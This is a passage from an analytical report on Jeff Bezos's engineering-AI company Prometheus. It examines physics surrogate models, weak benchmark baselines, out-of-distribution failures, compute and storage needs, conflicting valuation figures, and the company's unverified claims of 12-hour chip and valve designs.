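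Accelerated Understanding is working at a much larger scale, and said in August 2026 that its physics model had handled 5 trillion pieces of data in one prompt. Dastin compares this with reading *War and Peace* 5 million times, which is a bit misleading because physical data is more repetitive than text. Neighbouring points in a block of metal, for example, have almost the same temperature. But at two bytes each, 5 trillion numbers still fill 10 terabytes, more than the memory of 30 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, before the model has calculated anything. The company's announcement was about size, and Dastin's report gives no error rate or running time.

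Bezos told CNBC that Prometheus had run "certain benchmarks" internally in which some simulations were much faster than with traditional techniques. He gave no figures, and he didn't say how accurate the results were or which traditional technique the company had used for comparison, though the size of the speedup depends heavily on that choice.

### Faster than what?

Many published speed-ups in this field are overstated. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method. They judged that 60 of them, or 79 percent, had compared their AI model with a weak baseline. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish negative results.

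McGreivy and Hakim proposed two rules. Researchers should compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and they should choose a conventional method that is efficient for the problem. To illustrate the first rule, suppose a surrogate with a 5 percent error is 1,000 times faster than a very precise flow simulation. If a conventional program can also get within 5 percent using cells four times as wide, it needs 64 times fewer cells and a quarter of the time steps, or 1/256 of the computing. The surrogate is then only about 4 times faster than a conventional program of equal accuracy.

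Brandstetter (2025), a co-author of *AB-UPT*, responded to this criticism in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* by calling for stronger test problems. The car simulations are stronger tests because they are close to what industry uses and far harder than the simple flows in many older papers. But they don't fully answer the objection. Car makers also run simulations that average out the turbulence and need less computing, and a buyer needs to know how much faster the surrogate is than a simulation of that kind with a similar error.

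Weather forecasting provides better evidence. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model daily alongside its conventional one. It reported that the AI model was up to 20 percent better on some measures and used about a thousand times less energy per forecast. The comparison is a fair test because the Centre's conventional system is among the best in the world and the Centre had no reason to make it look bad. However, the AI model used a coarser grid, with points about 28 kilometres apart instead of 9, and took its starting conditions from the conventional system.

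So surrogates can beat excellent conventional programs. But weather models learn from decades of global records that combine observations with physics. Neither manufacturers nor Prometheus have comparable data, so the success in weather is weaker evidence for Prometheus than it first appears.

### Designs unlike the training data

A surrogate can be accurate on average but fail on the cases that matter most. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on FourCastNet, a weather model that Nvidia researchers had built with neural operators. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same records without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, then used both to forecast later storms of Category 5, the strongest kind.

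The two versions predicted ordinary weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones couldn't extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast Category 5 storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

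This is a serious problem for engineering, which often aims to go beyond existing designs. Bezos told Axios that asking for the same jet engine with 10 percent more thrust could mean a ten-year program. The new engine would run under conditions that the old ones never reached, and a surrogate trained only on the old ones might get it wrong in the same way FourCastNet got the storms wrong. Prometheus could simulate the more extreme conditions and add them to the training set without having to wait for them to occur, as it would with hurricanes, but it has to know which conditions to simulate.

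Searching for the best design makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent compares 10,000 brackets that are all equally strong, and the surrogate's errors are random with a typical size of 2 percent. The bracket that looks best will appear nearly 8 percent stronger than it is, only because the surrogate overestimated its strength the most. A better search finds such overestimates more efficiently. The agent therefore has to check its top candidates with full simulations, and engineers often add the results to the training set and retrain the surrogate.

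Training on more varied physics may help. *Walrus* (McCabe et al., 2025) trained one model on 19 kinds of problem, from plasma and sound waves to the flow of thick liquids. After some further training on new tasks, the model did better on them than earlier general-purpose models. That supports the idea of a broad physics model, but the problems were mostly fluid-like and very different from welding a bracket or machining a turbine blade.

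Errors are also more serious in engineering than in a chatbot. 宇航猿 mentions valves that burst under pressure and whole batches of chips that are scrapped. In an industry that has to satisfy safety regulators, a company would want to check far more than one answer in ten, and each check uses some of the computing that the surrogate was supposed to save.

### A different kind of cluster

A company that simulates and trains at the same time can't just copy a cluster built for language models, partly because simulation often needs more numerical precision. Simulation programs commonly use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, while AI companies train language models largely with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. If a one-metre bar stretches by a thousandth of a millimetre, its new length is 1.000001 metres. The 16-bit format common in AI training holds only two or three digits, so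 it rounds the length to 1 and loses the stretch. Training tolerates such rounding because each update is already a rough average over a batch of examples.

This affects which chips to buy. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100, the GPU that xAI used in Colossus, can do up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The newer B300 is much faster at AI training but can do only a little over one trillion. Nvidia offers software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic on low-precision circuits, and some simulations need less precision than others. Even so, a company's simulations might run better on older GPUs or ordinary processors than on the newest AI chips.

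Training on simulations can also take far more storage than training on text. A simulation with 150 million cells that records the pressure and three components of velocity in each, at eight bytes per number, fills 4.8 gigabytes for a single moment. One moment from each of ten thousand such simulations fills 48 terabytes, close to the size of Llama 3's entire training text, which is about 15 trillion word pieces at four bytes each. If the company kept a thousand moments from every run, it would need 48 petabytes. It may be cheaper to pass results straight to the training program and delete them, or to keep only the values at the part's surface, but then engineers can't go back for data they didn't save.

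The biggest difference for an infrastructure engineer is in scheduling. A large language model trains as one job in which thousands of GPUs wait for each other, so a single failure can stop them all. Simulations for a training set are independent, so a failure stops only one of them. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, 100,000 hours of single-processor simulations would have about two hardware failures, each losing five hours of work on average. The company would lose about 0.01 percent of its computing, while a badly protected training job on 100,000 GPUs can lose a quarter or more.

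Some automatically generated meshes will be faulty, and some calculations will never converge on an answer. Running times also vary, so the scheduler has to fit short simulations into gaps between long ones. If the company uses the surrogate to help choose which designs to simulate next, it also has to keep shifting machines between simulation and training. The largest simulations are more like language-model training, because they divide one object among thousands of processors that must exchange results at the edges of their regions in every time step.

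Independent simulations are well suited to rented computers in several places. Prometheus could run some on AWS and others with a different supplier, then send the results to its own cluster for training. That would fit what Bezos said about buying computing wherever he can find it, although he didn't say which work runs where. At 10 gigabits a second, the 48 terabytes would take about 11 hours to move. The 48 petabytes would take well over a year, so a company that kept that much data would have to train close to where it ran the simulations.

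It also changes which parts of Kosic's experience matter. If Prometheus trains one enormous physics model, it needs the skills he used on GPT-4. If it mostly runs millions of separate simulations and trains small surrogate models on the results, his two years at OnScale may be more useful than his work at xAI.

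## New money and the first performance claims, June to December 2026

Bezos and Bajaj gave their first interviews about Prometheus on 11 June 2026, two months after the news about Kosic. They had raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion. According to Hoffman, the investors included JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, DST Global, Arch Venture Partners and Bezos himself.

This price is more credible than the first round's because large outside institutions agreed to it. But nobody has disclosed how much of the $12 billion came from Bezos, and a bank may want his future business as much as it wants the shares. Hoffman mentions critics who suspect that Bezos used his influence to draw in institutions afraid of missing out on AI. The founders did little to answer these critics in public. They wouldn't tell Axios what their first product would be or when it would appear, though they may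 have shown investors more.

Prometheus will reportedly spend most of its $12 billion round, so at least $6 billion, on computing infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus raises $12B to accelerate industrial engineering projects*).

### $29 billion or $41 billion?

The Daily Tribune's *Bezos bets billions on engineering's next revolution* (2026) put the company's value at $29 billion. The founders' figure of $41 billion is higher by $12 billion, the amount of the new investment, so $29 billion is almost certainly the pre-money valuation and $41 billion the post-money one. If $41 billion had excluded the investment, Prometheus would have been worth $53 billion afterwards, a figure that doesn't appear in the coverage. The June investors therefore got about 29 percent of the company.

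Published totals for the money Prometheus has raised also differ. New Space Economy's *Jeff Bezos’ Prometheus* gives roughly $18.2 billion, the sum of the June round and the first round of $6.2 billion. Sacra gives at least $16.2 billion, apparently because it counted a smaller second round that the press had reported in April. In November Bezos put the total at about $14.5 billion, according to 宇航猿. Faisal (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO*, repeats Bezos's total next to the two rounds without mentioning that the rounds add up to $3.7 billion more.

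Bezos is in the best position to know, and 宇航猿's explanation is that the $12 billion included some earlier funding. If so, $3.7 billion was counted in both rounds, and only $8.3 billion of the June money was new. Investors may have pledged $6.2 billion in 2025 and handed over only part of it before June.

These figures also cast doubt on the valuation of about $30 billion that the Financial Times reported in February. According to Zawya's summary, that valuation excluded the $6.2 billion, so Prometheus would have been worth $36.2 billion after the investment. It would then have sold shares at a lower price in June than in the first round. The table shows how much the company's value would have changed between the end of the first round and the start of the second.

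| February's $30 billion | If all $12 billion was new | If $3.7 billion appears in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded the first round's money | Down 20% | Down 10% |
| Included it | Down 3% | Up 9% |

A fall of 10 or 20 percent would have been news, but none of the June coverage mentions one. So the $30 billion probably included the first round's money, and one of the newspaper's sources or someone summarising the story mislabelled it "pre-money".

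### An artificial general engineer

The founders call their goal an "artificial general engineer", a play on artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that can do almost any intellectual work. They mean an AI that can help design and manufacture any physical product. Hoffman's examples range from smartphones to skyscrapers, and Deutscher also includes drugs.

Bezos told Axios that the tools should make the cycle from idea to product at least ten times faster. For his main example, the more powerful jet engine, that would mean one year instead of ten. Faster calculation can't achieve this without faster prototyping. Prometheus intends to speed up both prototyping and pre-production, in which a manufacturer makes a small number of units before committing to a full production line. Deutscher points out that the company hasn't explained how.

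Prometheus isn't working on robotics or factory automation, although Bezos told Axios that customers could use its tools to design robots and factories. In November he also explained why he doesn't expect a chatbot to become an engineer. He said he could read a thousand books on gymnastics and still be a terrible gymnast, and that if you locked Newton, Einstein, Maxwell and three other great physicists in a room and asked them for a toaster oven, they probably wouldn't know where to start.

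This is a good argument against learning engineering only from text, but it is also awkward for Prometheus, which relies heavily on its own physics simulations for training data. Those simulations apply known physical laws, so they can show how hot the toaster's casing gets, but not that a supplier's hinges tend to arrive bent or that workers will fit a part upside down if its shape allows it. Prometheus gets some test results from manufacturers, which may fill part of this gap. Its ability to build a general engineer probably depends on these results, though they are a smaller share of its data and harder to get.

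### More engineers or fewer?

Bezos and Bajaj told Axios that their success would lead to more human engineers. Bajaj argued that people imagine far more than they can build, so they will attempt much more if building gets easier. Bezos went further and predicted a labour shortage. Hoffman is sympathetic to their view and cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that most of AI's contribution to economic growth by 2030 will come from people consuming more, including new kinds of goods, rather than from higher productivity.

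Whether this is right depends on how many more products people would want. Bezos told Hoffman that a job for 100 engineers over 10 years might become a job for 10 engineers over one year. That would cut the work from 1,000 engineer-years to 10, so there would need to be 100 times as many projects to keep the same number of engineers employed. According to 宇航猿, Bezos also predicted in June that if invention cost a tenth as much, it would create more than ten times as many opportunities. If there were exactly ten times as many projects, each needing 10 engineer-years, they would employ a tenth of today's engineers.

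Bezos meant both sets of numbers as rough illustrations, and demand could grow that much for some products. For example, small companies might order custom machine parts that they can't afford to have designed today. But airlines don't want 100 times as many models of jet engine. And even if engineering time were nearly free, companies would still have to pay for the factory and raw materials to make a new product.

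宇航猿 disagrees, noting that Amazon, where Bezos is executive chairman, laid off tens of thousands of people in a year while its chief executive pushed automation. That is weak evidence about engineers, since Amazon employs more than 1.5 million people in very different jobs. Axios thought Prometheus looked like both a replacement for engineers and an assistant to them. If the tools work as Bezos describes, they will probably replace engineers first in industries that make a few complicated products, with job growth elsewhere.

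### What Bezos claimed in November

The first performance claim with numbers came on 17 November 2026, when Bezos and Bajaj spoke at a Semafor conference in Menlo Park, California. According to 宇航猿, Bezos said the company's system could now design analog chips, radio devices and valves in 12 hours, work that used to take a team of 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months.

Tiarsmith also writes that the tools "designed" chips and radios in 12 hours, but Faisal writes that they can "complete simulations" for such products in that time. Faisal's claim is much smaller, because engineers run many simulations to produce one design. Faisal's article appeared two days after 宇航猿's and shares many of its details, so the different wording is probably a loose paraphrase, not a correction.

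Half a day is between 365 and about 550 times shorter than six to nine months, a far larger improvement than the tenfold one Bezos had promised in June. Both numbers can be right because the larger one covers only one stage of the work, while Bezos's covers all of it. If design takes nine months of an 18-month project, doing it in 12 hours makes the whole project only about twice as fast.

The claim's significance depends on which stage counts as a finished "design." An analog chip handles continuously varying signals, such as sound or radio waves, instead of ones and zeros. Engineers choose a circuit and set the size of each transistor. They simulate the circuit at different temperatures and with the small variations that manufacturing introduces, then draw the physical layout and simulate again, because the wires disturb the signal. A factory takes weeks or months to make the first chips,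 which engineers then test. The first version often needs changes.

Twelve hours can't include manufacturing, so the system's work must end with a layout at the latest. If the six to nine months included waiting for a first batch of chips and correcting it, Bezos's two figures don't cover the same work. Even a fair comparison would depend on the chip, since a simple amplifier is much easier to design than a complete radio receiver. Oddly, three such different products all take 12 hours. That could be a round number or a limit on how long the system may search.

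Nobody outside the company can judge the results yet. Prometheus hasn't published any designs or the specifications they had to meet, and its website showed little more than a logo in November. Neither 宇航猿 nor Faisal mentions a chip, radio or valve that anyone had made and tested. If Prometheus employees decided which designs were good enough, they may have used a stricter or looser standard than a customer would.

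Bezos also gave no figure for the computing, but it would probably cost less than the human team in his comparison. That team would spend between 5 and 15 engineer-years on a design, which costs $1.25 million to $3.75 million at an assumed $250,000 a year for each engineer. Running ten thousand GPUs for 12 hours at $3 an hour each costs $360,000, and the real number of GPUs may be far smaller. The system would still be cheaper than the least expensive team if one run in three produced a usable design, and cheaper than the most expensive team if one in ten did. Developing the system is the bigger expense. If Prometheus spends $6 billion on computing and each design saves a customer $2 million, it has to sell 3,000 designs to recover the money, even if it keeps the entire saving.

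The claims most likely mean that Prometheus can design certain components in about half a day, and that the designs pass its own simulations. That would be a real achievement, particularly for analog chips, because engineers still do much of that work by hand. Simulations of analog circuits are also fairly reliable, so a circuit that passes them has a decent chance of working. A valve is harder to trust without a physical test, because it can fail from years of wear or a casting flaw.

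### A Mars helicopter and two Blue Origin projects

An engineer at Prometheus who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, used a single prompt to ask the system to redesign it. According to 宇航猿, the system compared a four-rotor aircraft, a fixed-wing one and a helicopter with two rotors turning in opposite directions on one mast. It chose the two-rotor helicopter, which is very close to the real design. It also calculated details such as blade width for the thin Martian air, wrote a list of requirements, and asked the engineer questions when the request was unclear.

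The result, which impressed 宇航猿, is weak evidence that the system can invent anything. NASA has published a lot about Ingenuity, and a model trained on any of that material could have recalled the answer. A designer of the original is well placed to notice mistakes, but is also likely to regard the original as the correct answer. A better test would use an aircraft whose design is secret or one that no one has built. The system's questions are more promising, since customers rarely know exactly what they want at the start.

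Bezos also said that Blue Origin, his rocket company, was privately testing the tools on two projects. He had mentioned it in June as an example of a customer, and by November it was using the tools. He didn't identify the projects or give results, and it isn't clear whether a rocket has flown with a part that Prometheus helped to design.

Bezos has an interest in both companies in this test. He is joint chief executive of Prometheus and one of its main investors, and he funded Blue Origin, his rocket company, by himself for 26 years. By July 2026 he was raising about $10 billion for Blue Origin from outside investors at a valuation of $130 billion, according to Popa (2026), in *Bezos opens Blue Origin to outside investors at last*. He would benefit from a success because it would make Prometheus look useful and Blue Origin look advanced.

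The test still has some value. A bad part can destroy a rocket, so Blue Origin's engineers have strong reasons to reject one, whoever owns the company, and they can find faults that an AI researcher would miss. But they are unlikely to criticise the tools in public, and Blue Origin might keep using them for Bezos's sake when an ordinary customer would have stopped. It would be more convincing if an outside manufacturer paid for the tools and then renewed its contract. By late November Prometheus had announced no customers, according to Faisal, and it had no date for a public release.

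### What rivals have shown

In June, Hoffman asked Bezos whether the company's data was proprietary. Bezos replied that the work was so difficult that "the last thing I'm worried about is moats", meaning lasting advantages over competitors. Several companies are attempting similar work, but few have published results that allow a direct comparison.

Deutscher names Autodesk, Synopsys and Cadence as established competitors. All three have added AI to their engineering software, and their automation can, for example, check whether a component complies with regulations. Synopsys and Cadence matter most for the November claim because chip designers already depend on their programs. A fair comparison would be between Prometheus and a team using the latest of these tools, which may no longer need six to nine months.

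The start-up PhysicsX automates the simulation stage. 宇航猿 also lists P-1 AI and Neural Concept as competitors in engineering simulation, but reports no results from either.

Accelerated Understanding, the company that Anandkumar and Jenik kept building after Bajaj's offer, launched its physics model on 25 August 2026. Anandkumar told Dastin that businesses could use one model for any physics question they might have, instead of a separate mathematical model for each. This ambition is as broad as Prometheus's. The company wants to sell to businesses first. One of its examples is chip design, where the model would help choose materials and control temperatures with less trial and error in the lab. The model runs on clusters supplied by partners that Anandkumar wouldn't name.

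Its main published result, the 5 trillion pieces of data in one prompt, is about as hard to interpret as Bezos's 12 hours, because data capacity and speed don't measure how often the answer is right. Anandkumar has a stronger public record in at least one field, weather prediction. Dastin reports that an early project by her team at Nvidia was faster than the conventional calculations and as accurate.

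Periodic Labs is working on a different problem, the discovery of new materials. Liam Fedus, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, founded it with a former leader of materials research at Google DeepMind. They plan to combine AI with robot-run laboratories that can make the materials the AI suggests and measure their properties. Bezos, who is also an investor in Periodic, has not described an equivalent step for the 12-hour designs. Making and testing a small sample of material is much easier than making and testing a jet engine, which may be one reason Periodic started with materials.

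### Staff, premises and Kosic's position

Prometheus had about 250 employees in November, according to 宇航猿, compared with 150 in June. Both numbers are plausible, but they imply that hiring sped up from about five people a month in the first half of the year to about 20. The company's advisers included the chief scientist for the US Army's ground systems and Chase Johnson, a former lawyer for the defence company Anduril. Their backgrounds suggest it wants to sell to the defence industry, which was also a target of the reported plan to buy manufacturers.

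In August 2026 Prometheus leased about 9,300 square metres of the former American Steel site in West Oakland, California. 宇航猿 writes that the company wanted the building for its heavy industrial power supply. The space is more likely to be a workshop for making and testing what Prometheus's system designs than a place to house computers. Furnaces, machine tools and test equipment also need a lot of electricity, and the space is only a tenth the size of the warehouse xAI bought for Colossus 2.

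By early December, Prometheus had not announced a data center of its own or a contract to buy chips. It hadn't published a title for Kosic either. The only one available was "builder", from his LinkedIn profile.

The latest description of Kosic's job is from 20 November, when 宇航猿 wrote, without citing a source, that he runs Prometheus's computing infrastructure. The same article dates his arrival to early 2026, which fits the other evidence. He was probably still at Prometheus in early December, because neither he nor the company had announced a departure. But the press took months to report his earlier moves, so a recent departure could easily have gone unnoticed.
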